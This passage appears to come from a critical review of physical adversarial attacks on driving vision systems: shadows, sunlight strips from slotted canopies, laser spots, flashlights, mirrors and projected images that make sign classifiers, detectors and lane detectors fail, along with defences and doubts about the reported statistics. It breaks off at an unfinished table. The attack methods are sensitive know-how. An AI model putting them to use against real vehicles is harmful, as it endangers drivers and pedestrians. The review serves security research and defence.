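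Zhong and colleagues also say that the effect would return at the same time on later days if the weather didn't change much. That seems too optimistic for part of the year. The sun's path shifts fastest around the equinoxes, when, by the same geometry, the shadow at 8:30 would move by about 3 centimetres a day, roughly as far as it travels in two minutes. An attack that works for only a minute or two could therefore fail at the planned time after a day or so. Near the solstices the sun's path hardly changes, and the card could stay in place for longer.

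### What the attacker needs and can't choose

The attack needs one strong light source, because any other light brightens the shadow and raises k towards 1. At night the attacker has to bring a lamp, which removes much of the attack's advantage over other light attacks.

Zhong and colleagues also couldn't choose the wrong label in advance. A shadow can only darken a sign, and a triangular shadow of fixed darkness has only six adjustable numbers, the coordinates of its corners, so the attack probably can't produce most labels on a given sign. Their second stage only stabilizes whichever wrong label the search finds, so an attacker who wants a car to read a speed limit of 25 as 80 may get 35 instead.

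### Training with shadows and with edge maps

Zhong and colleagues tested one defence, retraining both classifiers with a shadow of random shape and darkness on each training picture, much like the earlier training with random laser beams. The share of pictures on which the attack failed rose from 1.73% to 40.93% on LISA-CNN and from 9.53% to 25.57% on GTSRB-CNN. (The 1.73% seems to be a misprint for 1.77%, since the attack's success rate was 98.23%.) Successful attacks took more queries, 850 instead of 91 on LISA-CNN and 465 instead of 127 on GTSRB-CNN, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The training clearly helps, but the attack still succeeds on more than half of the American signs and about three quarters of the German ones.

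In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022) gave the classifier a fourth input channel alongside red, green and blue. In one version, this channel holds a threshold map, where a pixel is white if it is brighter than the weighted average of the 3 by 3 pixels around it and black otherwise. A shadow darkens a pixel and its neighbours by about the same factor, so the comparison usually gives the same result. For example, a pixel of 180 whose neighbours average 150 is white, and it stays white when a shadow reduces those values to 72 and 60. The map changes much only along the shadow's border. In the other version, the channel holds an edge map made with the Canny method, a standard way of tracing outlines. The researchers also trained the classifier on pictures with random shadows and on sheared, rotated and shifted copies.

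The table gives the share of GTSRB pictures on which the attack failed, as averages over five trials.

| Defence of GTSRB-CNN | k = 0.20 | k = 0.43 | k = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63% | 9.53% | 33.27% |
| Training with random shadows | 15.89% | 28.38% | 55.30% |
| Threshold map | 73.82% | 76.63% | 78.57% |
| Edge map | 75.41% | 78.02% | 85.46% |

The improvement is large, and accuracy on clean pictures remained at about 98%. As shadows get darker, the edge map loses more of its protection than the threshold map does. Wang and colleagues had expected this, because the Canny method applies one pair of limits to the whole picture, whereas the threshold map compares each pixel only with its surroundings. Some of the gain may come from the training set, which was also larger and more varied.

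Wang and colleagues appear to have run the swarm search again on the defended classifiers, because the number of queries differs between the two defences. That is a fairer test than reusing old shadows, since the search could use the confidence scores to adapt to the defence. But they didn't test an attacker who knows about the edge maps and plans around them. Such an attacker might use shadows with nine corners, or place a shadow so that its border resembles part of a digit. The search also doesn't need very many queries to beat the defence. With k at 0.43, a successful attack on the edge-map classifier took 456 on average, about the same as Zhong and colleagues needed after their simpler retraining. Wang and colleagues call their work a starting point and consider the protection insufficient for reading road signs.

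### Older pictures of the same sign

Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, tested the attack on Google Street View pictures instead of the standard datasets. They used pictures of five American signs (stop, yield, merge, turn right and pedestrian crossing), located each sign by its outline and drew an optimized shadow on it in software. LISA-CNN misread all five, with confidence between 78 and 94%. A version trained with random shadows read two of the five correctly, the stop and yield signs. Five pictures are too few to estimate a rate, but the result agrees with the 40.93% that Zhong and colleagues measured on LISA.

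Their own defence looks up three earlier Street View pictures of the sign at the same location and takes a majority vote over the labels of those pictures and the current one. It returned the right label for all five signs. However, the classifier had labelled all 15 old pictures correctly, and three matching votes out of four decide the result whatever the current picture shows. The test therefore shows only that LISA-CNN can read unshaded Street View pictures. A map with the signs marked on it would protect a car in the same way, and both would fail when a sign is really changed. If the authorities lower a speed limit, the vote still returns the old limit. Etim and Szefer propose a warning whenever the current label disagrees with the earlier ones, which seems more useful than the vote.

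Another option is to repair the image before classifying it. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes SafeSign, a program that fills in the affected parts of a sign and leaves the classifier unchanged. It reportedly improved average accuracy by up to 54.8% against attacks using infrared light, lasers, projectors and shadows. General shadow-removal software could serve the same purpose, but the neural networks it relies on are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, describes attacks on such networks that add stronger noise to the bright areas and weaker noise to the shadow, where people would notice it more easily.

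### Newer classifiers in 2026

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) report the most recent test on sign classifiers in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. They computed shadows using the old GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, then tested whether the attacks transferred to four larger networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and two vision transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16.

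On the German signs in GTSRB, accuracy fell from 96–99.5% on clean pictures to 57–71% on shaded ones. On the American signs in LISA, it fell from about 99% to 58–62%. The transformers did better than the ResNets on the German signs but not on the American ones. An attacker who can't query the target still causes errors on roughly 30 to 40% of pictures, compared with more than 90% for an attack fitted to the old classifiers. Some of those errors might occur with any shadow of that size, but again there is no random baseline to check this against.

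Their defence, LAMDA, changes how the classifier is trained but uses no shaded pictures. A vision-language model writes a short description of each sign, covering features such as its shape, colours and symbols, and a text encoder turns the descriptions and the sign names into lists of numbers. During training, the classifier learns to bring its internal representation of a picture close to the encoded description of the correct sign. A second term in the loss uses the similarity between sign names. After training, the classifier runs without the text, so it is no slower than before.

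LAMDA raised accuracy on shaded pictures by 3.3 to 12.5 percentage points on GTSRB and by 4.5 to 10.2 on LISA. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, ResNet-18's accuracy on shaded pictures fell by 6.4 points, so the content of the descriptions seems to matter. Even with LAMDA, the four networks misread 24 to 35% of the shaded pictures. All four reached 99.99% accuracy on clean GTSRB pictures with LAMDA, including two that had started at 96%, and this result deserves an independent check.

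MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared LAMDA with nine common defences, such as JPEG compression, blurring, added noise and random resizing. Most of these increased errors under shadows. Median filtering, for example, lowered ResNet-18's score on GTSRB by another 12.8 points. This is understandable, since such filters remove fine noise but not a single large patch like a shadow, and they blur the small digits on the sign. The comparison allowed only clean training pictures, so it left out the obvious alternative of training with random shadows. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also leave attackers with access to the defended network to future work, and their own physical experiment used stickers rather than shadows.

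### Shadows and strips of sunlight on the road

There seems to be no published test of optimized shadows against an object detector, but researchers have tested shadows against lane detectors, the programs that find the painted lines on a road. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, used the CARLA simulator to add 14 kinds of misleading but natural features to roads, including cracks, tyre marks, reflections and the shadows of fences, railings, wires and streetlights. Shadows reduced the lane detectors' accuracy the most, by up to 7.20%, although nobody had optimized them. A railing can cast a row of thin shadows, and both the shadows and the bright gaps between them can look like painted lines.

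*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) describes an attack that uses those gaps. The attacker puts up a canopy with two long slots on private land beside the road. The canopy shades the road, and the slots let through two strips of sunlight, which the researchers call negative shadows. They used a genetic algorithm to choose the length, width, angle and position of the strips against three lane detectors, CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. All three mistook the strips for lane lines when the strips were about as wide as real lines, longer than 10 metres and turned by less than 15 degrees from the true lane. The researchers attribute this to software that removes shadows before the lane detector runs. A simpler explanation is that a bright strip of the right width looks like a painted line, and their main experiments don't show which explanation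 is right.

They then attacked Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in simulation. A single strip never took the car off course, because the car kept returning to the real line or the kerb, but two parallel strips formed a false lane. With strips 35 metres long, 93.33% of runs ended in a violation, which would be 14 of the 15 combinations of three road scenarios and five speeds.

In a test on closed ground, a 2022 Honda Civic running Openpilot followed two 18.5-metre strips of sunlight out of its lane and into cardboard barriers. The marked lane was only 1.6 metres wide, narrower than the Civic (about 1.8 metres) and less than half the width of a normal American lane, so the car may have left the real lines more readily than it would on an ordinary road. The canopy hung about 3 metres up. The researchers also calculate that a canopy at 10 metres could shade more than 60 metres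 of road when the sun is low. At that distance, however, the strips would be too blurred to keep their shape, because the sun is half a degree wide. Over the 58 metres from canopy to road, light from a 12-centimetre slot would spread into a faint band about half a metre across.

The attack is hard for people to notice. In simulated driving videos, 80% of participants missed the strips on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. In clear-weather videos without strips, 86% reported nothing unusual, so the strips hardly increased the number of people who reported something unusual.

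Filters protected lane detectors as poorly as they had protected sign classifiers. Added noise and blurring did almost nothing, and JPEG compression removed 39 to 45% of the false lines, but only at a setting that ruins the image. Tracking the lane over many frames, which makes the system less likely to accept a line that suddenly appears, prevented 58.5 to 68.0% of the false lines.

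## Laser spots, flashlights and reflected sunlight by day

Lamplight that brightens a sign at dusk may be barely visible on the same sign in the sun. Researchers have tried to solve this by concentrating laser light into small spots, using strong flashlights, and redirecting sunlight with a mirror. Their experiments, from 2022 to 2024, targeted classifiers from that period or earlier.

### Ten green dots on a stop sign

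Chengyin Hu and colleagues describe *Adversarial Laser Spot* as the first light-based attack that works in the daytime. Small spots suit a weak laser because they concentrate its light. A 5-milliwatt green pointer emits 3 lumens, which can double the light on a sign facing the sun if the spot is no more than 9 millimetres wide. Ten such spots would cover about 0.2% of a 60-centimetre stop sign. On a sign facing away from the sun, each spot could be 19 millimetres wide, and ten would cover about 1%.

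In software, each spot is a circle described by five numbers, two for its centre and three for its colour. A genetic algorithm searches for a set of spots that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. It starts with a population of random sets and submits a picture of each to the model. It then replaces the worst tenth of the sets with copies of the best tenth, swaps parts between sets with a probability of 0.7 and alters them at random with a probability of 0.1. This repeats until one set makes the model give a wrong label.

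The digital test used ResNet50 and 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it had classified correctly, with 10 to 50 spots on each picture.

| Colour of the spots | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.8% | 237.6 |
| Red | 82.6% | 204.9 |
| Green | 87.7% | 143.0 |
| Blue | 78.7% | 241.3 |

However, the researchers write that they generated the spots at random in the digital test and used the genetic algorithm only for the physical one. If so, the table shows how often a random search succeeds with around 200 queries, but not what the algorithm adds. It is also puzzling that green did best here, while blue was the most effective in a separate test that varied the number of spots. In that test, 15 spots succeeded on about half of the pictures and 35 spots on about 70%.

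For the physical test, the researchers mounted ten green laser pointers on tripods, aimed them to match the simulated picture and photographed the result with an iPhone 6s. Indoors, all 25 photographs fooled ResNet50. Outdoors, the attack on a stop sign succeeded in 80.56% of photographs taken head-on, 77.78% at an angle of 30 degrees and 41.67% at 45 degrees.

The three rates come from 108 outdoor photographs and correspond to 29, 28 and 15 successes out of 36. The true head-on rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90% even if the 36 head-on photographs were independent, and they aren't, because they all show the same sign. The researchers conclude that the spots are more robust than the laser beam, which they list at 77.40% head-on. They copied that figure from the earlier study, rounding it slightly, and didn't rerun the attack on their own sign. With one fewer success, the spots would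 have scored 77.78%, almost the same as the beam.

The claim about daytime is hard to assess because *Adversarial Laser Spot* does not report the ambient light, laser power or distance. Daylight varies widely, and an upright surface facing the sun can receive more than twenty times as much light as it would on an overcast day. Green light is also a poor choice for a stop sign because red paint reflects little of it. The dots would have to be much brighter than the ambient light to be visible, unless they fell on the white letters.

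The dots may not have caused all the errors either. Outdoors, ResNet50 mostly gave labels such as "park bench" and "lawn mower". These don't resemble a sign with green dots but would suit a photograph taken in a park or on a lawn, so the model may have labelled the surroundings. The researchers report no photographs of the same sign without the dots, which would have shown how often that happened anyway.

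The transfer results raise the same doubt. The researchers ran the 72 successful outdoor photographs through seven other classifiers, and DenseNet mislabelled every one. In the digital test, it mislabelled only 55 to 76% of the pictures that had fooled ResNet50. Inception v3 mislabelled 3 of the 29 head-on photographs but 12 of the 15 taken at 45 degrees, although the dots worked worst on ResNet50 at that angle. Some of these classifiers may have had trouble with the sign itself, especially from the side.

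### Coloured lamps and focused flashlights

Hu, Shi and Li (2022), in *Adversarial Neon Beam*, replaced the laser pointers with coloured lamps that cast round patches of light. Each patch has a position, a colour, a radius and an intensity. The search adds one patch at a time, tries random versions of it and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. With 20 patches at an intensity of 0.7, the attack succeeded on 84.4% of ImageNet pictures in the digital test, after an average of 189.7 queries. The real lamps reached an intensity of only 0.6, and the researchers used at most four.

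Outdoors, the lamps fooled ResNet50 on 108 of 132 photographs of a street sign, or 81.82%. Hu and colleagues report success rates of 100% head-on, 100% at 30 degrees and 33.3% at 45 degrees, which don't quite match the overall rate. Their transfer percentages imply that they took 45, 43 and 44 photographs at the three angles. If so, the attack must have succeeded on 20 of the 44 photographs at 45 degrees, or 45%, to reach 108 in total. The researchers criticise laser attacks for failing in daylight but don't say what time of day they took their own photographs.

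A flashlight casts a broader spot than a laser and gives far more light than a laser pointer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Light can be Dangerous*, used a flashlight because, they write, cameras can't capture a laser beam in daylight. They describe the spot by parameters an attacker can physically control, then search for good values with random restarts, as in the original laser attack. The attack succeeded on up to 93.7% of pictures in the digital test and up to 84% outdoors, where the target was a traffic sign classifier. Typical results may be lower.

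Li and colleagues call their attack "robust" in non-bright settings but only "feasible" in bright ones, and a rough calculation supports this distinction. A focused flashlight that puts 1,000 lumens into a circle 30 centimetres wide adds about 14,000 lux. This makes the circle 2.3 times as bright on a sign facing away from the sun but only 1.3 times as bright on a sign facing it. The same light would brighten a wider circle even less.

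### Sunlight through coloured film

A mirror avoids this problem because the light it reflects gets stronger as sunlight does. In the daylight measurements from Paris, upright surfaces facing the sun received about 37,000 lux more than those facing away. A mirror that sent 90% of this difference onto a sign facing away from the sun would make the lit area about four times as bright. On a sign facing the sun, the area would be about 1.7 times as bright. A projector that adds 2,000 lux brightens a sunlit sign by only 4%.

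*Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022) proposed a reflected-light attack for dim conditions, where shadow attacks don't work. In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) reflected sunlight with a mirror. They put a sheet of coloured transparent plastic and a paper cut-out in front of the mirror to give the reflected light a chosen colour and shape. When there was no sunlight, they used a flashlight. Their attack is black-box and uses the model's confidence scores.

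The search needs a way to describe outlines with different numbers of corners. The shadow attack let each corner of a triangle move freely, but with more corners this can produce outlines that cross themselves. Wang and colleagues instead place all the corners on a circle with centre (x, y) and radius r. An angle a₁ gives the first corner:

x₁ = x + r · sin(a₁), y₁ = y + r · cos(a₁)

The second corner is the point on the circle directly opposite the first. These two points alone make a line. A second angle adds a third corner to make a triangle, and the point opposite that corner completes a rectangle. A third angle allows pentagons and hexagons.

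For example, on a circle centred at (112, 112) with a radius of 50 pixels, an angle of 0 degrees gives corners at (112, 162) and (112, 62). A second angle of 90 degrees adds (162, 112), which makes a triangle. Adding the point opposite the third corner, (62, 112), turns the triangle into a square. The first two corners always lie at the ends of a diameter, so every triangle has a right angle. The search therefore covers fewer triangles than the shadow attack does, but it never has to reject an impossible outline.

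The outline also has a colour and an opacity α, so a triangle or rectangle takes nine numbers. The attack searches with a particle swarm, as the shadow attack does, using 50 circles with 50 shapes drawn on each. Besides the two usual pulls, a third pulls each particle towards the circle whose 50 shapes together lowered the model's confidence most. This favours places in the picture where many different shapes lower confidence.

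### Digital and physical results of the mirror attack

In the digital test, Wang and colleagues attacked six ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet50 and VGG16, using 1,000 images. The average success rate across the six was 77.9% for lines, 97.98% for triangles, 99.23% for rectangles and 99.53% for hexagons. They also drew shapes on 200 digital images of stop signs. GTSRB-CNN misclassified all 200 with every shape, while the success rate against LISA-CNN rose from 68.5% with triangles to 97.5% with hexagons.

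These rates probably overstate what reflected light can do, because the software paints over the picture instead of adding light to it. In effect, it computes

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · colour

with α limited to 0.7 for every shape except the line. If the chosen colour is black, white paint recorded at 180 can fall to 54, although no mirror can darken a sign like that. If the colour is white, black paint recorded at 8 can rise to 181, which is far beyond what a mirror could do in daylight. The digital test comes closer to sticking coloured, half-transparent film on the object.

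Unlike most of the studies so far, *RFLA* includes a random search for comparison. With the colour fixed at white, random triangles fooled the six classifiers on 81.5% of pictures on average and optimized triangles on 95.13%. On ResNet50, the rates were 79.2% and 95.4%, according to the preprint's appendix. Random search therefore achieves most of the optimized attack's success rate, which isn't surprising given the number of attempts. The first round alone tries 50 shapes on each of 50 circles, making 2,500 pictures, about three times as many as the laser beam attack needed on average. Letting the colour vary adds only about 3 more percentage points for triangles.

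The attacker has little control over which error the model makes. When the researchers tried to force a particular wrong label on the classifier WideResNet50, they succeeded only about 21% of the time. They suspect that a single-colour patch is too simple for this. Rectangles computed on ResNet50 also fooled the other five models on 38 to 60% of pictures.

The physical test was much smaller, with only six pictures. The researchers used ResNet50 to compute rectangles for the digital versions, then shone light of matching shape onto printed copies. They used white light and seven colours of film. The light reflected through a film differed in colour from the film, so they recorded the reflected colours first and limited the search to those. They took 48 photographs with each light source from 2 metres away, presumably one for each combination of picture and colour.

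| Light source | Photographs | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 48 | 39 | 81.25% |
| Flashlight | 48 | 42 | 87.5% |

VGG16 and DenseNet121 gave exactly the same rates as ResNet50. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack transfers well in the physical world, but in the digital test the rectangles had fooled these two models on only about 44% of pictures. Real light is less precise, so it seems unlikely to transfer so much better. The light may have washed out so much of the print that any model would have failed, or the rephotographed prints may have been hard to recognise even without it. The researchers checked that the model recognised the six prints without added light, but they report no photographs with rectangles in random places. In the digital test, random white triangles worked on about four fifths of the pictures, so a physical rate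 of 81% doesn't show that the optimization helped.

They also give examples in which GTSRB-CNN misreads a stop sign under reflected light, once as a speed limit of 30 with 99.99% confidence. They don't report a success rate for signs, so the 81.25% applies only to printed pictures at close range.

Distance would be a problem on a road. As with the slots in the canopy, the sun's width blurs the edges of a reflected shape, by about 9 centimetres for every 10 metres between mirror and sign. At 10 metres, a triangle with sides of 10 centimetres would look much like a round blob. At that distance, the patch would also drift by about 4 centimetres a minute unless someone kept turning the mirror to follow the sun. Wang and colleagues say the attack would probably fail in fog or rain.

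### Patches of light that nobody aimed

Windows, car headlights and gaps between trees also throw patches of light on signs. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* that such patches could mislead a sign classifier even without an attacker. They use a plain round patch, which is also what a small mirror of any shape produces from a distance.

The first step was to build a light simulator. The rule from the shadow attack changes only the lightness of a pixel, and when the researchers used it to brighten a sign instead, the result looked wrong. Real light also changed the strength of the red and produced reflections on the black parts. They therefore trained a neural network G to predict the change. Its inputs are the picture x and a mask M, which is 1 where the light falls and 0 elsewhere:

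simulated picture = x + G(x, M)

During training, the network learns to reduce the average squared difference between the simulated picture and an example of the same sign with light on it. For the digital tests, the researchers made these examples by editing pictures instead of photographing real light. They took four pictures of each kind of sign, adjusted the colours by hand until a bright patch looked natural, and repeated this with patches of random size and position. The digital results therefore depend on the researchers' judgement of what looked natural.

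For real signs, they retrained the network on video. They filmed each sign twice, once with a patch of light moving over it and once without, and marked a pixel as lit if its colour differed enough between the two videos. Black lettering changed so little under the light that they needed extra steps to include it.

The search adjusts the circle's centre and radius by zeroth-order optimization, a way of estimating gradients that Zhong and colleagues had abandoned in their work on shadows. When the estimated gradient is too small to follow, the search restarts from a random circle. Hsiao and colleagues report that their method performs slightly worse at first than a particle swarm or a random-restart search, but overtakes both as the number of queries grows.

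They divided the stored pictures by average lightness on a scale of 0 to 100, counting those above 60 as day and those between 10 and 30 as night. For each dataset they attacked two classifiers, the small network from earlier studies (CNN-1) and a more accurate one (CNN-2).

| Signs | Classifier | Accuracy without added light | Success, 40 queries | Success, 120 queries | Success, 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
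| German, day | CNN-1 | 91.5% | 50.4% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
| German, day | CNN-2 | 98.5% | 49.2% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| German, night | CNN-1 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| German, night | CNN-2 | 98.8% | 85.6% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| American, day | CNN-1 | 99.9% | 76.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| American, day | CNN-2 | 99.9% | 63.8% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| American, night | CNN-1 | 99.2% | 76.1% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
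| American, night | CNN-2 | 99.2% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Daylight clearly protects the German signs. With 120 queries, the attack does about 30 points worse on them by day than at night. Hsiao and colleagues say that the American signs don't show this trend, and suggest that the American dataset, LISA, has more night pictures to train on. But their figures support that claim about the trend only for CNN-1. On CNN-2, the attack does 26 points worse by day. They also say that success levels off after 120 queries in almost every case, but on the German day pictures it rises by another 10 or 11 points.

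The column for 40 queries gives the best evidence about unaimed patches. A search over three numbers needs at least three or four queries per step, so 40 queries allow only about ten steps. Within those steps, the attack succeeds on about half of the German day pictures and on most of the others, so a typical sign must have many places where a bright patch causes an error. The researchers don't report how often a single random patch causes one. That figure matters most for their claim about natural light, because a reflection from a window isn't adjusted over repeated attempts.

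A circle also worked about as well as more complicated outlines, or better. With 120 queries on 100 test pictures from each dataset, circles succeeded on 81.3% of the German signs and 63.2% of the American ones, while outlines with three to five corners reached 69 to 79% and 30 to 43%. This is compatible with the gains that Wang and colleagues found with more corners, because their search could use thousands of queries and outlines with more numbers to adjust take longer to optimize.

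For the physical test, Hsiao and colleagues lit four traffic signs on their campus with sunlight reflected from a round mirror by day and with a flashlight at night. The classifier misclassified all four signs in both conditions, with higher confidence at night. In one example, it classified a "general caution" sign as "right-of-way at the next intersection" with 62% confidence by day and 99% at night.

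The test used real signs outdoors, which makes it more relevant to traffic than tests on printed pictures at 2 metres. But four successes out of four would still happen about one time in sixteen if the true success rate were only a half. The study doesn't report the ambient light level, the number of frames or any result for patches in arbitrary positions. The attack is also less discreet than the result suggests, because the researchers needed a 20-second video of light moving over each sign before they could compute where to aim.

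### Retraining and image filters

Hsiao and colleagues also retrained their classifiers on pictures from the attack. With 120 queries by day, the attack's success rate on stored pictures then fell from 61–65% to 17–18% for the German signs and from 73–82% to 12–21% for the American ones. Retraining helped less in other studies. Li and colleagues reduced the success rate of their flashlight attack from 92.2% to 54.8% in software. Hu and colleagues reduced the success rate of their coloured lamps only from 84.4% to 70.7%, although they trained on 1.35 million pictures with simulated patches.

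The difference may be partly due to the number of possible patterns. Three numbers define a single circle of light, so the training pictures can include close matches for almost every version of the attack. The lamp attack combines 20 patches of varying colour and position, which leaves far more combinations that the model has never seen. A limit of 120 queries also favours the defender. All of these results come from digital tests, so they don't show how the retrained models would cope with real light.

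Filters helped much less than retraining. Hsiao and colleagues tried JPEG compression, random resizing with padding, and a neural network that cleans up pictures, which changed the attack's success rate by between −6 and +5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found JPEG compression somewhat more useful on ImageNet pictures, but their rectangles still succeeded on 70.5% of them. The rectangles also fooled two Inception models that other researchers had hardened against fine digital noise, succeeding on 67.8% and 57.6% of pictures. Training against small changes to many pixels therefore gives only partial protection against one large patch of colour.

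## A projected image that hides a stop sign

A projector can colour hundreds of small areas of a sign separately, whereas a mirror or flashlight casts a single patch of light. In *SLAP* (short for "short-lived adversarial perturbations"), Lovisotto and colleagues used a projector to hide a stop sign from the detectors YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN and to make LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN misclassify it. The perturbations are short-lived because the attacker can switch the projection on for one particular car and leave no trace afterwards. A sticker would affect every passing car, which the researchers expect would arouse suspicion.

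The attack is white-box, and the optimizer uses the network's gradients to adjust the projected picture's 25 by 25 grid of coloured cells. It also needs information about which colours the projector can produce on the sign.

### Measuring what the projector can do to the paint

Lovisotto and colleagues didn't model the projector, the ambient light, the camera and the paint separately. They measured the combined effect on the sign itself:

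1. They recorded the sign without any projection.
2. They projected 27 plain colours one after another and filmed the result. The 27 colours are all the combinations of three brightness levels (roughly none, half and full) in red, green and blue.
3. They grouped the sign's pixels by their original colour and averaged what the camera recorded for each group under each projected colour. Every average gives a triple of surface colour, projected colour and recorded colour.
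4. They fitted a small neural network with two hidden layers, which predicts the recorded colour from the other two.

For blue light on the sign's red paint, for example, the triple consists of the original red, pure blue and the slightly altered red. The network learns from many such triples how each paint responds, and estimates the effect of projected colours that fall between the 27.

The camera's sensor is noisy in dim light, so the researchers took the median of ten consecutive frames for each colour. The camera also needed a few frames to settle after each change of light, so they inserted ten frames without projection between colours.

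The fitted network's error was below 1% per colour channel, or less than 3 levels out of 255. This is the error on the triples used for the fit, so it doesn't show how well the network predicts colours that the researchers never projected. The fit is also specific to one sign, one projector set-up and one level of ambient light. Filming the colours and fitting the network each took less than two minutes. The researchers filmed the colours with a webcam and used an iPhone X for the attack, so the attacker evidently doesn't need to measure the colours with the victim's camera.

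### The three parts of the loss

Write x for the picture of the plain sign, w for the projected picture and P(x, w) for the appearance that the projection model predicts. The optimizer looks for the w that minimizes

average over t and m of J( f( t + m · P(x, w) ) ) + λ · ‖P(x, w) − x‖ + TV(w)

In the first part, t is a picture of a road, m places the sign in it at a random size and angle, and f is the network under attack. J measures how strongly f still detects a stop sign, so it falls as the network does worse, whereas the loss in the one-line recipe for digital attacks rises. For a classifier, J is the score of the label "stop", and for a detector, it is the sum of the stop-sign scores of all boxes. J includes all boxes because a detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one sign and then discards all but the best. If the attack lowered only the best box from 0.9 to 0.3, a neighbouring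 box at 0.8 would take its place.

The averaging is called expectation over transformation. Lovisotto and colleagues varied the sign's size, angle and brightness, and the road behind it. They drew the sign on a post because earlier research had found that the post helps detectors recognise it. They also varied the sign's proportions, because many detectors squeeze the camera's wide picture into a square, which makes signs look narrower.

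The second part limits how much the predicted appearance can differ from the plain sign, and λ sets the weight of this limit. The third part, total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring cells. It favours smoother pictures, which lose less when the camera blurs them. The coarse grid similarly helps the same picture work from near and far.

To improve w, the optimizer computes how J changes with each recorded colour and multiplies this by how the recorded colour changes with each projected colour, which it gets from the projection model. Another function keeps every projected value between 0 and 1, the range the projector can display. One run had 50 rounds of 600 newly generated pictures and took less than ten minutes for YOLOv3 on a graphics card of the time.

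### Five levels of light in a lecture theatre

For the indoor test, the researchers put the projector 2 metres from a real 60-centimetre stop sign. Projecting plain white added about 800 lux at the sign. They dimmed the ceiling lights for the darkest setting, used them normally for the next and added a floodlight for the three brightest. At each light level, they measured the colours again and computed a new picture for each of the four networks. They then filmed the sign from 1 to 12 metres away and from up to 30 degrees to either side, collecting 3,438 to 7,862 frames per projection.

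The attack succeeds in a frame if the network detects no stop sign with a score above its threshold. For the classifiers, the researchers drew a box around the sign by hand and tracking software followed it from frame to frame, so the classifiers didn't have to find it.

The second column is a calculation from the 800 lux and shows how many times brighter a white projection makes the sign.

| Ambient light (lux) | Brightening | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN |
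|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 7.7 times | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| 180 | 5.4 times | 90.53% | 99.95% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| 300 | 3.7 times | 56.51% | 99.81% | 96.5% | 14.0% |
| 440 | 2.8 times | 56.34% | 98.44% | 49.5% | 3.3% |
| 600 | 2.3 times | 12.79% | 69.05% | 17.8% | 0.4% |

The figures for the classifiers come from the tests of defences, and the figures for the detectors come from the tests of transfer. The transfer tests also include the classifiers and give somewhat lower rates for them, such as 7.2% and 57.5% at 600 lux. Lovisotto and colleagues don't explain the difference.

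In the dimmest setting, the attack worked at nearly all distances and angles. The amount of light needed to stop it depends heavily on the network. At 300 lux, Mask R-CNN was almost safe from the attack, but YOLOv3 still missed the sign in 96.5% of frames. LISA-CNN misread most frames even at 600 lux, slightly brighter than an ordinary office.

Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, or from a faint reflection of the sign in a window. This may explain why it resisted the attack better, since a projected image changes the colours inside the outline but not the outline. Mask R-CNN was also much slower, taking 300 milliseconds per picture compared with 22 for YOLOv3, which is a serious disadvantage in a car.

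The researchers also filmed the sign without a projection, at 180 lux. All four networks mostly recognised it, although LISA-CNN occasionally missed it. The researchers report no indoor tests without a projection at the other light levels, and none with plain white or random colours projected onto the sign. They also tried the attack on a give-way sign and a bottle at 180 lux, but only in a few photographs, and they give no success rates.

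### Driving towards the sign before sunset

The outdoor test took place on a private road in Oxford, shortly before sunset in early October. The sign was 2 metres above the ground, with the projector about 2 metres in front of it. A car approached at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on while an iPhone filmed from inside. The researchers reused the pictures they had computed indoors for 120 lux, which was also roughly the light level on the sign.

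From about 18 to 7 metres away, both classifiers misread the sign in every frame, and both detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The headlights made no noticeable difference, though Lovisotto and colleagues expect that high beams would weaken the attack. The result suggests that an attacker could prepare images for several light levels in advance and switch between them as it gets dark.

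At this speed, the car covers those 11 metres in about three to four seconds. The phone recorded 240 frames a second, but as with the videos of shadows, the test is closer to a few trials than to hundreds. The test also began close to the sign. A car braking gently from 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop, so it would have to detect the sign well before that point.

A miss rate of 77% might not be enough to make a car run a stop sign. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence for detectors, includes a driving simulation in which the car starts to brake once it has detected a stop sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. If a car checked 20 frames a second during the Oxford approach and missed the sign in 77% of them, it would still detect the sign in at least 12 frames. Whether two of those were consecutive would depend on how the misses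 were distributed. A car that keeps a sign in memory after a brief detection would be even harder to fool.

In an appendix to the preprint, Lovisotto and colleagues add graphs for outdoor tests at 190, 280 and 450 lux but don't state the rates. They say the darkest test, at 120 lux, took place at about 5:40 p.m. on a clear day, some 40 minutes before sunset. They cite about 400 lux for a clear sunset, so the sign was probably in shade. An attack on a more exposed sign would have had to take place later in the evening.

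### The same projections on other models

The researchers ran the indoor videos through every other network to see whether projections made to fool one network also fooled the others. They also submitted frames to Google's Vision service, whose internals they didn't know. The table gives the share of frames in which each system missed the sign.

| Computed for | Tested on | 120 lux | 180 lux | 300 lux | 440 lux | 600 lux |
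|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
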